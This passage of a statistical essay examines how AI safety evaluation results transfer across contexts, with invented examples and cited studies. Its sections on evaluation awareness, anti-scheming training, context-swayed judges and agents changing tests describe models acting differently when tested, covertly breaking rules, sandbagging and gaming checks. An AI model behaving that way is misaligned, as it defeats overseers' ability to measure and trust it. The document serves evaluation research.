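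Dubiński and colleagues tested the two features separately on models trained to give false answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's, misaligned responses to the exact training instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and those to similar or opposite instructions disappeared. When DeepSeek V3.1 learned from another model's answers with the written reasoning included, 3.1% of its responses to the exact instruction were misaligned, compared with 18.4% in an earlier test without reasoning. Learning from its own answers didn't reliably help Qwen3-32B, but including reasoning helped somewhat.

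Even the most consistent of these results are averages. The random draw reduced losses for each of the seven models across 228 contexts combined, but it could still have increased them in some contexts. With only four to six games in each, a small increase in losses in any one context would be hard to distinguish from chance.

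## Can results be carried over to contexts that were never tested?

A customer whose mix of uses differs from the benchmark's can reweight the published context-specific effects instead of running a new test. Suppose 10% of a company's requests come from English chat, 60% from chat in other languages and 30% from agents. The invented safety training would then have an average effect of

0.10 × 12 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.30 × (−10) = +0.6 points

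Nobody has tested the training on this company's requests. The calculation assumes that, in each context, the training has the same effect for the company's requests as it had on the benchmark.

### From Los Angeles to New York

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when such a calculation is legitimate. They call the problem transportability. In their example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in every age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall result from Los Angeles may be wrong for them. The natural solution is to keep the result for each age group and weight it by New York's ages:

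P\*(E | do(C)) = sum over contexts of P(E | do(C), B) × P\*(B)

The asterisk marks the target setting, here New York. The formula multiplies the probability of the outcome with the treatment in each tested context by that context's share in the target setting, then adds up the results. Subtracting the same sum calculated without the treatment gives the average effect in New York. This requires no experiment in New York, only a count of the people there in each age group.

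The formula has two conditions:

1. The experiment tested every context that occurs in the target setting.
2. What the treatment does within each context is the same in both settings.

Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transporting*, a tutorial for epidemiologists, that the first condition works in one direction only. A context that the experiment tested but the target lacks doesn't affect the result, because its weight is zero. They add that an analyst who wants the effect in percentage points can ignore any factor that doesn't change the size of that effect, and any factor equally common in the experiment and the target.

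Stability within contexts is harder to check. Pearl and Bareinboim show why by replacing age with language proficiency. Suppose nobody recorded age, and proficiency is correlated with age but has no influence on the treatment or the outcome. The two cities differ in proficiency. If this is only because New Yorkers learn languages younger, the cities have the same ages and the overall result from Los Angeles applies unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, it doesn't, and the recorded data can't distinguish the two cases. A New Yorker may also be much older or younger than an Angeleno with the same proficiency, so even the effect among proficient speakers can differ between the cities.

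Benchmark categories can have the same defect. A long request in a benchmark might be a hard puzzle, while a long request in real use might be a short question with an email pasted below it. A customer who weighted the results by length would then treat two different kinds of request as one context.

Pearl and Bareinboim's method is to draw the causal diagram and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. An analyst who leaves a mechanism unmarked is claiming that it works the same way in both. If the analyst marks every mechanism, no experimental result can be carried over. The diagram also shows when the formula needs different weights. If the intervention changes how common each context is, each context should be weighted by its share after the intervention. With the invented safeguard that encouraged users to bring harder requests, a developer who counted easy and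 hard requests before the release would use the wrong weights.

The two data sets may not record the same factors. Webster-Clark and colleagues carried over results from a chemotherapy trial of 3,871 women enrolled between 2002 and 2010 to 46,739 women diagnosed between 2018 and 2022. One factor that might change the effect was HER2, a protein that some breast tumours produce in excess. The trial had no HER2 result for 53% of its patients, compared with 10% in the later data, so the researchers had to combine "negative" and "unknown" into one category. A developer who records the language of test items but not of customers' requests has the same problem.

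### What else has to be in place

Deaton and Cartwright (2018) argue that a cause usually needs help from other factors, which they call support factors. A television left on can burn down a house, but only if there is also something like faulty wiring and flammable material. A trial shows that a treatment worked with the support factors present in the trial. If they are rarer elsewhere, the average effect will be smaller there, and if they are missing, the treatment may do nothing.

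Deaton and Cartwright's main example is paying poor families to send their children to school. The payments work only if people want the money, don't strongly object to schooling, and live near a working school. These conditions hold in many countries, so the policy often succeeds. Even so, 29 estimates of its effect on attendance range from −8 to +38 percentage points, and four don't show the expected rise.

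A 2012 book by Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie gives an extreme example, a contraption in which flying a kite sharpens a pencil. An experiment on the machine would prove that flying the kite sharpens the pencil, but the result would be useless to anyone without the machine. *When randomization is not enough* applies the same idea to beta-blockers, a class of heart drug whose trials reached different results. The drugs reliably lower the heart's demand for oxygen, but whether patients benefit depends on the population and the health system.

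Safety interventions need support factors too. An instruction to ask the user before making a payment works only if somebody is there to answer, so it may do nothing for an agent that runs overnight. A review step needs a reviewer who sees enough of the task to spot the mistake. People also have to act on a system's output. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for recommending employment programmes. The caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations.

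Reweighting can account for a support factor that was measured and varied in the trial, but not for one that never varied. As Deaton and Cartwright point out, a trial run while inflation is low contains no cases of high inflation to give more weight to. Likewise, a benchmark that contains only single messages has no multi-turn conversations to give more weight to.

They also doubt that Pearl and Bareinboim's more general method avoids the difficulty. With randomisation, researchers don't need to know everything else that influences an outcome, but they do need to know it to apply the result in a new setting. This is true, but it applies to every prediction about a new setting, including the guess that the result will be the same. Pearl and Bareinboim at least make the assumptions explicit, and they complain that researchers usually "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

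### Class sizes in Tennessee and California

A well-known failure in education supports Cartwright's argument, although Raudenbush (2018) recounts it in defence of trials. *On randomized experimentation in education*, his reply to Deaton and Cartwright, describes an experiment in 79 Tennessee schools that randomly assigned kindergarten pupils and teachers to small or large classes. Random assignment gave both kinds of class equally good teachers, and children in small classes learned more. California then set aside about a billion dollars to make classes smaller, and people came to regard the policy as a failure. The state needed many more teachers, many of the new ones seem to have been unskilled, and richer districts apparently lured good teachers away from poorer ones.

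Raudenbush concludes that the trial was excellent and that California misapplied it. Earlier studies without random assignment had sometimes suggested that large classes were better, almost certainly because good teachers attract more pupils. Anyone who relied on those studies would have applied a wrong estimate of the effect to California. He argues that random assignment is often decisive for finding out what something new does when researchers introduce it deliberately. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, a tutorial for mental health researchers, reports the similar defence that a result has to be right about the people in the study before it can be right about anyone else.

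His other argument is that many education trials run at several sites at once. If the effect varies between schools, researchers can test explanations for the variation and use them to predict the effect elsewhere. The equivalent for a developer would be to test an intervention in several customers' products instead of one.

Raudenbush and his opponents agree more than their tone suggests. He accepts that generalising from a planned intervention is often somewhat speculative, and they accept that a trial can show that a treatment is capable of working somewhere. His defence is a good argument against replacing experiments with incident logs, but evidence about the new setting is still needed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly recommends that each study specify the population, task, organisation and AI system its findings are meant to cover,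 and that readers treat a single study as evidence about one configuration.

### How much harm can 10% hide?

If some contexts in the target setting were never tested, the transport formula has nothing to put in for them. But it is still possible to calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose the invented training gains 8.2 points on average in the tested contexts, weighted by how common they are in real use, and that these contexts make up 90% of use. In the other 10%, the training could at worst turn every safe response into an unsafe one, an effect of −100 points, and at best do the opposite:

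lowest: 0.90 × 8.2 + 0.10 × (−100) = −2.6 points

highest: 0.90 × 8.2 + 0.10 × 100 = +17.4 points

With an untested share u, the overall effect is certain to be positive only if (1 − u) × 8.2 is greater than u × 100, which means

u < 8.2 / 108.2, or about 7.6%

An 8-point gain in the tested contexts therefore doesn't guarantee an overall benefit if one request in ten is of an untested kind. If the developer had tested only chat, 60% of the invented deployment would be untested, and the overall effect could be anywhere from −56.8 to +63.2 points.

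Nobody expects a real training to do quite so much damage, and further assumptions narrow the range.

| Assumption about the untested 10% (invented figures) | Lowest overall effect | Highest overall effect | Harm becomes possible when the untested share reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.6 | +17.4 | 7.6% |
| Without the training, 80% of responses there are safe | −0.6 | +9.4 | 9.3% |
| The effect there lies between −10 and +12, the extremes in the invented table | +6.4 | +8.6 | 45% |
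| The training never does harm there | +7.4 | +17.4 | Never |

The developer can measure the 80% safe rate in its existing product before releasing the trained model. Knowing this rate helps limit the range of possible changes, because it can't fall by more than 80 points or rise by more than 20. But it doesn't much limit the possible fall, which is the change that matters.

Assuming that untested contexts resemble tested ones narrows the range far more, but it is the assumption most likely to be wrong. A developer who had tested only the two kinds of chat would have seen effects of +4 and +12, and might have concluded that agents would gain at least 4 points, when in fact they lose 10. The assumption that the training never does harm is a version of Skyrms's condition, so a developer who uses it to show that the training is safe in untested contexts is assuming the conclusion. To justify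 either assumption, a developer would need to explain how the training works and which support factors it needs.

These ranges also treat the 8.2 points as exact. Sampling error would widen them further.

### When the model recognises the test

Untested contexts can differ from tested ones in whether the model believes it is being tested, which is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with language or task. Models sometimes recognise that they are probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If this changes a model's behaviour, the belief is a background factor like any other, except that it is likely to be common in tests and rarer in use. Webster-Clark and colleagues list a requirement for transporting results that evaluation awareness can violate: being in the study must not itself change the outcome.

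Dividing the benchmark into subgroups won't reveal the problem. Suppose the invented model recognises nine in ten English chat items as tests. Where it does, the training raises the rate of safe responses by 14 points, and where it doesn't, the training lowers the rate by 6. The benchmark would show

0.90 × 14 + 0.10 × (−6) = +12 points

If the model suspected a test in only 5% of real English conversations, the effect in use would be

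0.05 × 14 + 0.95 × (−6) = −5 points

The evaluators could divide English chat into homework, medicine and cooking, but if the model recognised tests equally often in all three, each would show the same +12, and that figure would be wrong for real use. When Anthropic's chat training didn't carry over to agent tasks, testers could find this out by adding such tasks to the evaluation, but they can't so easily add items that aren't tests. They could divide the items by whether the model seems aware of being tested, but Pearl's criterion rules this out if the training makes the model better at recognising tests.

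This has already made the results of one promising intervention harder to interpret. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against acting covertly. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in 26 evaluations unlike the training. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

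The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test of their alignment. The researchers therefore tested the effect of this awareness and found that it reduced covert actions, while unawareness increased them. They could not rule out that awareness caused part of the improvement.

The finding doesn't show that the training does harm in real use, or even that it fails there. Showing either would require comparing trained and untrained models when neither suspects a test. The training may well help whether or not a model suspects a test, but by less than the headline figures suggest. Those figures can't support the claim that covert actions would be about thirty times rarer in real use.

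### What models represent and what they write

Evaluators can look for evaluation awareness in what a model writes or in its internal activity, and the two methods can give very different results. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared them in six open-weight models. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" from "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then checked whether it also separated real conversations from items in MASK, an honesty benchmark.

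In all six models, the internal measure separated real conversations from test items, at least in the best layer of each. Given one of each at random, it ranks them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the models rarely wrote anything about being tested. Another model read 3,000 responses from each and found even a weak hint of awareness in only 0.17% to 6.1% of them. The internal measure was also a poor guide to which responses would contain a hint.

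Discarding every response that mentions a test would therefore still leave many items that the model distinguishes from real use. But the 70% figure doesn't prove that the models identified these items as tests. Real conversations differ from benchmark items in style and subject, and a model could distinguish them by those differences alone. The figure also comes from the best layer, and some layers did worse than guessing.

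Pushing the internal activity of four of the models towards the "evaluator" side made them write about tests more often. The experiment didn't measure whether they behaved more safely. Heidari and colleagues could examine successive stages of training in two models. In both, the distinction was already present before fine-tuning, became clearer with the first round, and then stayed much the same.

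The developers of the largest models report evaluation awareness too. Heidari and colleagues cite 2026 system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI and an earlier one from Google, but note that such reports use different measures, so their rates aren't comparable. According to an Anthropic card, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

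### Judges that respond to context

A language model that marks the responses may be sensitive to context too. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (April 2026) gave three openly available models the same 1,520 responses to mark as safe or unsafe. They changed only a short note in which they told the models either that low scores would lead to retraining or permanent shutdown of the model that wrote the responses, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

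The largest shift occurred when DeepSeek-R1-32B judged subtly harmful answers from one benchmark. It marked 33.1% of them as unsafe without a note and 23.3% with the note about release, although Gupta and colleagues had expected that note to make the judges stricter. On a second benchmark, the same note raised the rate for the same kind of answer from 34.9% to 37.2%, though chance could explain a rise that small.

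The typical effect was much smaller. The paper reports average shifts towards leniency of 2.2 to 3.5 points over the two safety benchmarks, depending on the judge and the note, but its detailed results give averages of only 0.3 to 2.6 points. All nine averages still show a shift towards leniency, but the judges became more lenient in only 46 of the 72 comparisons. They became stricter in 16 and didn't change in 10. Some of the leniency was an improvement, because the judges stopped marking some safe answers as unsafe.

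Gupta and colleagues add that R1's written reasoning never mentioned the consequences in 4,560 judgments. They searched for mentions using a list of keywords that includes ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production". At least one of these would probably appear by chance in so much reasoning about harmful content, so finding no matches may reflect a fault in the search.

A lenient judge does limited damage if it is equally lenient with and without the intervention. If it misses half of all unsafe responses, a true gain of 12 points will look like a gain of 6, but a gain won't look like a loss. The error can be more serious if the judge is given different information about the two versions. In the invented example, 25% of agents' responses are unsafe without the training and 35% are unsafe with it. If the judge is told that the trained version is about to be released, and therefore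 misses 30% of its unsafe responses (roughly the largest relative drop that Gupta and colleagues found), it will mark 24.5% of that version's responses as unsafe. If it also catches every unsafe response from the untrained version, a loss of 10 points will look like a gain of half a point.

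## How can evaluators test whether an effect has the same sign everywhere?

The invented safety training's 10-percentage-point reduction in agents' safety is an assumption of the example. An evaluator testing a real model would have only a sample of responses, so an observed loss of 10 points could be due to chance. Suppose the invented benchmark has 1,000 items, the evaluator runs each one with and without the training, and the observed rates happen to match the true rates exactly.

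| Context (invented figures) | Items | Observed effect | Standard error | Effect ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 700 | +12 points | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Chat in other languages | 200 | +4 points | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Tool-using agents | 100 | −10 points | 6.4 | −1.6 |

The standard error shows how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. For now, these figures treat the responses with and without training as independent. An effect about two standard errors from zero is significant at the usual 5% level. If there were no effect, an estimate at least that far from zero would occur less than once in 20 times. The evaluator has found a significant benefit in English chat and no significant effect elsewhere.

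### Three hypotheses

The same results can test three different hypotheses:

- No average effect: the effects, weighted by the mix of contexts, add up to zero.
- Equal effects: the effect is the same in every context.
- No harmed context: the effect is zero or positive in every context.

The average of +8.2 points is almost five standard errors from zero, so the evaluator can confidently reject the first hypothesis. The evaluator can also reject the second, using a standard test for interaction, meaning a difference in effect between contexts (p = 0.002). But a difference in effect doesn't show that anyone is worse off, because effects of +12 and +4 points would also differ, and both are positive.

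Whether effects are equal can also depend on whether they are measured as differences or ratios. If training cuts unsafe responses from 20% to 10% in one context and from 4% to 2% in another, the effects are 10 and 2 percentage points, but the unsafe rate halves in both. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data" warns that this choice complicates interactions whenever the outcome is yes or no. The sign of an effect within a context is the same on either measure, which is a good reason to test the third hypothesis separately.

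### The Gail–Simon test

The statisticians Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for qualitative interaction in 1985. It is still the most widely used test of this kind, according to *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (2020). Its null hypothesis is that the effects are all zero or positive, or all zero or negative. If the intervention clearly helps in one context, as it does in English chat, rejecting this hypothesis means that it does harm in another.

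The test has three steps:

1. Divide each context's effect by its standard error and square the result.
2. Add up the squares for the positive effects, and separately for the negative ones.
3. Take the smaller of the two sums.

If the true effects all point the same way, only chance can produce estimates that point the other way, so the smaller sum should be small. In the invented results, the sums are 43.9 for the positive effects and 2.4 for the negative one. The smaller sum gives p = 0.14, so the test doesn't reject the hypothesis that all the effects have the same sign, even though the training does harm agents.

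Gail and Simon applied their test to a trial of two breast cancer treatments in 1,260 women. The table shows the difference between the treatments in the share of women alive and free of disease after three years. The figures come from *Subgroup analysis and multiple outcomes*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook.

| Age and progesterone receptor level | Difference between treatments | Difference ÷ standard error |
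|---|---|---|
| Under 50, low | +16.3 points | 2.07 |
| 50 or over, low | −11.4 points | −1.65 |
| Under 50, high | −4.7 points | −0.77 |
| 50 or over, high | −15.1 points | −2.76 |

Only one group has a positive difference, so the smaller sum is 2.07 squared, or about 4.28. The ordinary interaction test gives p = 0.0096 and the Gail–Simon test gives p = 0.088. The trial therefore provides fairly strong evidence that the difference between treatments varies, but only weak evidence that it changes direction.

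Heller and Solari (2023), in *Simultaneous directional inference*, analysed the same data with a newer test and got p = 0.0403. The test examines each group in the direction of its own estimate, doubles the p-value to allow for choosing the direction from the data, and requires significant evidence in both directions. They conclude with 95% confidence that each treatment was better in between one and three groups, which is more useful than knowing only that the signs differ. However, only the newer test is significant at the 5% level, so a researcher could run both and report the preferred one. Evaluators should choose the test before they see the results.

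*Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the likelihood ratio test, the type that Gail and Simon used, as biased and not very powerful. Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024), in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*, show why for the case of two contexts. If the estimates are independent, the test rejects the hypothesis that the signs agree when the estimates have opposite signs and each is more than 1.64 standard errors from zero. When both true effects are zero, the test rejects only once in 200 times, although a 5% test could do so once in 20. It rejects almost as rarely when two tiny effects have opposite signs, so it almost never detects the difference. Miller and colleagues still recommend it, because the alternatives that have more power when the effects are near zero can reject the hypothesis even when the estimates barely differ from zero.

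If the evaluator in the invented example combined the two kinds of chat, the loss among agents would be 1.55 standard errors from zero, just short of the 1.64 needed to detect a reversal. With the same rates and 113 agent items instead of 100, the test would detect it.

### A loss that isn't significant

The result for agents shows no statistically significant harm, but it doesn't rule harm out. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −22.6 to +2.6 points, so the data are compatible with a loss twice as large as the true one. With 100 agent items, the test's power, or chance of detecting an effect of a given size, is only about 34% for a 10-point loss. Reaching 80% would take about 325 agent items.

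*Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* makes the same point about patients. A non-significant difference in one group doesn't establish that two treatments are equally good there. A difference that is significant in one group but not in another also doesn't show that the effect differs between the groups.

The right test for a difference between subgroups compares the sizes of the effects, taking their standard errors into account, instead of comparing their p-values. *Subgroup analysis and multiple outcomes* describes a trial of vitamin D for pregnant women in which the supplement significantly raised calcium levels in bottle-fed babies (p = 0.0002) but not in breast-fed babies (p = 0.44). The breast-fed group was much smaller (166 babies, compared with 454), and a direct comparison of the two effects found no significant difference (p = 0.22).

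### The cost of confirming every context

Even a powerful Gail–Simon test can't prove unanimity, because failing to find a harmed context doesn't show that every context benefits. To prove unanimity, an evaluator has to reject the hypothesis that at least one context doesn't benefit, which requires a statistically significant benefit in every context.

Suppose training helps in ten independent contexts, and the test in each has 80% power. The chance of confirming all ten benefits is

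0.8^10 = 10.7%

The evaluator would therefore fail to confirm a true claim about nine times in ten. To confirm it 80% of the time, the evaluator would need a power of 0.8^(1/10), or about 98%, in each context.

If the training raises the safe rate from 80% to 85%, a test with 80% power takes about 900 items, each run with and without the training. Testing ten contexts with 98% power in each takes about 1,800 items per context, or 18,000 in total, which is twenty times as many as the evaluator would need to detect the same gain on average. If the gain in one context were 1 point, from 80% to 81%, that context would need about 25,000 items for 80% power. The total number of items therefore depends heavily on the context with the smallest benefit.

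Skyrms's weaker condition, that a cause never lowers the probability of its effect, isn't easier to confirm. If the training makes no difference in some context, about half of all experiments there, however large, will show a loss. The evaluator can show only that any loss is smaller than some tolerance. If 80% of responses in a context are safe both with and without the training, the evaluator needs about 4,900 items for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 2 points.

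Comparing effects is expensive too. Suppose the average effect over a whole benchmark has standard error s. Each half of the benchmark has half the data, so the effect in each half has standard error √2 × s. The standard error of the difference between them is

√(2s² + 2s²) = 2s

Detecting a 5-point difference in effect between two halves of the items takes about four times as many items as detecting a 5-point average effect, or 3,600 instead of 900. This is because the difference has about twice the standard error of the average effect, and halving a standard error takes four times as much data. Detecting a 2.5-point difference takes 14,400 items.

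*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to pay particular attention to statistical power when they study interactions. It also sets a p-value threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. Meeting this stricter threshold with 80% power takes about 70% more cases. Benchmark runs are usually much cheaper than the experiments on people that the guidelines cover, so evaluators have less reason to run a study that is too small.

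A single context where the intervention does harm disproves unanimity, but testing more contexts makes a false alarm more likely. Holm's method controls this risk. The evaluator compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

### Learning about one context from the others

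Evaluators with few items in a context can use what they know about other contexts. One method is partial pooling, which moves each context's estimate part of the way towards the average:

pooled estimate = average + B × (context's estimate − average)

B = τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects between contexts. The noisier an estimate is, the further it moves towards the average. This corrects for luck, which usually contributes to the most extreme results. The table shows the method applied to the invented results with two values of τ, using the benchmark average of +8.2 points.

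| Context (invented figures) | Own data only | Pooled, τ = 5 points | Pooled, τ = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | +12 | +11.6 | +11.9 |
| Chat in other languages | +4 | +5.9 | +4.7 |
| Tool-using agents | −10 | +1.4 | −4.7 |

If the evaluator assumes that effects vary by only 5 points between contexts, the estimated effect for agents changes from a loss to a small gain. Three contexts are far too few to estimate this variation (τ) well, so the result depends mostly on the assumption. Partial pooling works better with dozens of similar contexts. Agents may also differ too much from chat for chat results to be of much use in estimating the effect for agents.

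Evaluators who use the method should report the probability of harm as well as the pooled estimate. The chance that the training harms agents is still 37% with τ = 5, and it is 81% with τ = 10.

A factorial design instead varies several factors in one experiment, so every run provides evidence about all of them. An evaluator might combine two languages, two task types and two scaffold types, and test the training in all eight resulting contexts. Half of the runs then contribute to the estimate for each language, and the same runs are used again to estimate the effects for each task type and scaffold type.

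This partly answers Dupré's argument that 31 yes-or-no factors create about 2.1 billion contexts, too many to study. The evaluator can assume that the training's effect depends only on each factor separately and on pairs of factors. There are 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs, so the evaluator has to estimate 497 quantities: one average, 31 adjustments for single factors and 465 for pairs.

Predicting effects from only single factors and pairs assumes that larger combinations don't matter. Suppose an evaluator tests seven of the eight contexts in the smaller design and finds a gain of 8 points in each. The evaluator would then predict a gain of 8 points in the eighth context. That prediction will be wrong if the training does harm only when all three factors are present, as they are in that context.

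Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, report a small factorial study with agents that do office work, such as approving payments. They varied whether the request reminded the agent which permissions to check, and whether the evidence was in one place or had to be combined from several records. In 2,784 runs with six models, the reminder raised the safe rate by 0.3 points when the evidence was in one place and by 2.3 points when it was spread across records. The difference of −2.0 points has an interval from −4.9 to +0.9, so the study didn't detect an interaction. This result doesn't show that the reminder works equally well in both contexts, and four of the models were already so safe that a reminder could hardly help.

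### Harmed cases in a context that improves

A benefit within a context can also hide harm to individual cases. Suppose the safe rate in one context rises from 70% to 80%. Perhaps a tenth of the cases went from unsafe to safe and nothing else changed. Or perhaps 30% went from unsafe to safe and 20% went the other way. The two rates alone can't distinguish these possibilities. The share of cases that went from safe to unsafe must lie between

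lowest: the fall in the safe rate, or zero if it rose

highest: the safe rate without the intervention or the unsafe rate with it, whichever is smaller

For the rise from 70% to 80%, this gives a range of 0% to 20%. In the invented table, the range is 0% to 8% for English chat, 0% to 26% for chat in other languages, and 10% to 35% for agents.

Evaluators can run the same request with and without the training and count the changes directly, whereas medical researchers usually can't narrow this range by observation. This also affects the precision of the average. If the training made 10 of the 100 invented agent items unsafe and improved none, the standard error would fall from 6.4 to 3.0 points and the loss would be clearly significant. If it made 35 unsafe and 25 safe, the standard error would rise to 7.7 points.

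Testing each item once with the intervention and once without can still be misleading, because models respond partly at random. Suppose training raises the chance of a safe response from 70% to 80% on every item. In one pair of runs, 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of the items will, on average, go from safe to unsafe, although the training made none of them riskier.

Evaluators can separate such flips from real harm only by repeating runs. If training lowers the chance of a safe response to one request from 90% to 60%, an evaluator needs about 29 runs with the training and 29 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Doing this for 1,000 requests takes about 58,000 runs.

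Two runs with the training and two without are enough to estimate how much the effects vary overall. Pairing the runs gives two separate differences for each item, each −1, 0 or +1. The evaluator multiplies the two differences and averages the products over the items. If every item's safe rate rose from 70% to 80%, the expected average is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If instead 30% of the items went from never safe to always safe, 20% went the other way and the rest didn't change, it is 0.5. A high average shows that the training affects items differently, but not which items it harmed, or whether it harmed any.

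Zhao and Lin's results show why flips are hard to interpret. They compared 486 matched pairs of runs in which an agent had no permission for some action. In one run the company's records made this clear, and in the other the deciding record was missing. In 45 pairs the agent took the action only when the record was missing, and in 10 it did so only when the record forbade it. In those 10 pairs, the missing information may have made the agent more careful, or the difference may be chance. Each model attempted each version of each task only three times, which is too few to tell.

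### Random assignment during an agent's run

An agent may make dozens of decisions in one task, and a review step might help with some and hinder others. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, studied this by randomising which decisions were reviewed within each run. Whenever the agent proposed to use a tool, there was a 50% chance that a second model would review the proposal. Otherwise, the software carried it out directly. The reviewer could approve the proposal, replace it or suggest a question for the user.

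The reviewer saw a random selection of proposals, whereas the invented safeguard saw mainly difficult ones. One run can provide evidence about several kinds of decision, but all the decisions in a run share one final result, so the researchers treated whole runs, not single decisions, as independent. Reviewing one proposal may matter less if the reviewer will also see the next one, so they also had to specify what happens later in the run. Their main estimates assume that later proposals are still chosen for review at random.

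One experiment used ToolSandbox, a simulated phone with 33 tools for tasks such as sending messages and setting reminders. The agent was GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, and the researchers measured task performance, not safety. For tools that handle time and calculations, review raised the score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to +3.8). For one tool in this group, which builds a timestamp from a date and time, the estimate was +6.9 points (95% interval +1.2 to +12.6). An evaluator who looked only at the group's result would have missed a promising use for the reviewer.

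The finding is tentative because the researchers reported results for 49 groups of decisions and, as they acknowledge, did not correct for multiple comparisons. Even if review had no effect in any group, we would expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero. The timestamp result has a p-value of about 0.02, and the simplest correction for 49 tests requires one below about 0.001, though that correction is too strict here because the groups overlap. To show that review helps more with timestamps than with the other time tools, the researchers would also have to test the difference between the two effects.

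Sawarni and colleagues call for separate randomised trials, with the interventions and comparisons chosen in advance. They made a start on this in simulated customer service, where they used randomised runs to predict the benefit of nine policies, such as reviewing every request for order details, then tried each policy in 456 new runs. All nine improved the agent's success rate, and eight of the results fell within the predicted intervals. This suggests that the method can predict which reviews will help, at least for a small model on a familiar benchmark.

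Another experiment tested an intervention meant to do harm. After a coding agent failed an attempt at a programming task, it received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules by changing the tests. The harmful note raised the rate of violations by 5.7 points when the agent's code passed at least 80% of the tests, and by 0.3 points when it passed fewer than half. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors from zero. This is better evidence of an interaction than the timestamp result, although the researchers also compared several other states.

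### Comparisons fixed in advance

The main experiment in *DEPUTYBENCH* shows the benefit of choosing comparisons before seeing the results. Zhao and Lin registered their design before starting 5,058 runs with six models on 28 office tasks. They recorded some changes during the runs, including an update to the scoring rules that they say they made before anyone inspected the results.

One registered comparison kept the request the same and changed only whether the company's records authorised it. Every model carried out the authorised version more often than the forbidden one, by 70 to 98 percentage points, and all six results remained significant after Holm's correction. The researchers could confirm the same sign in every model with reasonable effort because the effects were so large, but few safety interventions will have effects of this size.

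A second comparison changed irrelevant details, such as names and the order of records. The researchers measured how often a model both completed the authorised version and avoided harm in the forbidden one. Like Gringras, they set an equivalence margin in advance, at 5 points either way for the average over the six models.

| Model | Change in success after irrelevant edits | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
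| GPT 6 Luna | −5.4 points | −13.7 to +2.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −5.4 points | −10.1 to −1.2 |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | −1.2 points | −8.3 to +6.0 |
| Gemini 4 | +0.6 points | −3.0 to +4.2 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | +1.2 points | −3.0 to +6.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | +4.2 points | −1.2 to +10.1 |
| Average | −1.0 points | −3.3 to +1.3 |

The average passes easily, but Gemini 4 is the only model that passes on its own. Gemini 3.8 Flash probably got worse. GPT 6 Luna has the same estimated loss but a wider interval, so a check for significant losses alone would flag Gemini 3.8 Flash and miss GPT 6 Luna.

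Zhao and Lin also looked for patterns they hadn't planned to test. Agents took forbidden or unverified actions 6.8 points more often when the deciding record was missing than when it clearly refused permission. Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 such actions taken when the record was missing. Without those tasks, the gap shrinks to 1.8 points (interval −0.7 to +4.3). Because the researchers chose the four tasks after seeing the results, they present this breakdown as exploratory. A new set of privacy tasks, chosen before any runs, would be a fairer test of whether missing records are especially dangerous in privacy tasks.

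## Should an intervention have to help in every context before it is adopted?

More testing could establish exactly what the invented safety training does in each context, but the developer's decision to release it also depends on how common each context is, how bad a failure there would be, and what else the developer could do. So two people can agree that the training is a mixed cause and still disagree about using it.

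In *Causal Generalizations and Good Advice*, Hitchcock ties the causal question more closely to the decision. He starts from the fact that causal claims guide action. For example, knowing that smoking causes lung cancer gives a person a good reason not to smoke. He argues that this claim describes probabilities that would make it rational for someone guided by them not to smoke, and concludes that its truth is partly subjective. On a view like this, "the training makes the model safer" is good advice for a company that runs only chat but bad advice for one that runs only agents.

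### Five rules

Suppose the developer has to use either the trained or the untrained version for everything. It could follow any of these rules:

- **Best average:** adopt the training if its average effect is positive.
- **Average weighted by severity:** multiply the effect in each context by how bad a failure there is, and adopt the training if the average of the results is positive.
- **No context made worse:** adopt the training if it helps in at least one context and does no harm in any.
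- **Best result in the worst context:** find each version's lowest safe rate, and choose the version whose lowest rate is higher.
- **Limited loss:** adopt the training if its average effect is positive and no context loses more than a stated margin, here 2 points.

The best-average rule is Dupré's test for a cause used as a decision rule, and the rule against making any context worse is Skyrms's test used the same way. The table applies all five rules to the original training and to the milder alternative, which lowers the result for agents by 1 point instead of 10.

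| Rule (invented figures) | Original training (+12, +4, −10) | Milder training (+12, +4, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Best average, benchmark mix | Adopt (+8.2) | Adopt (+9.1) |
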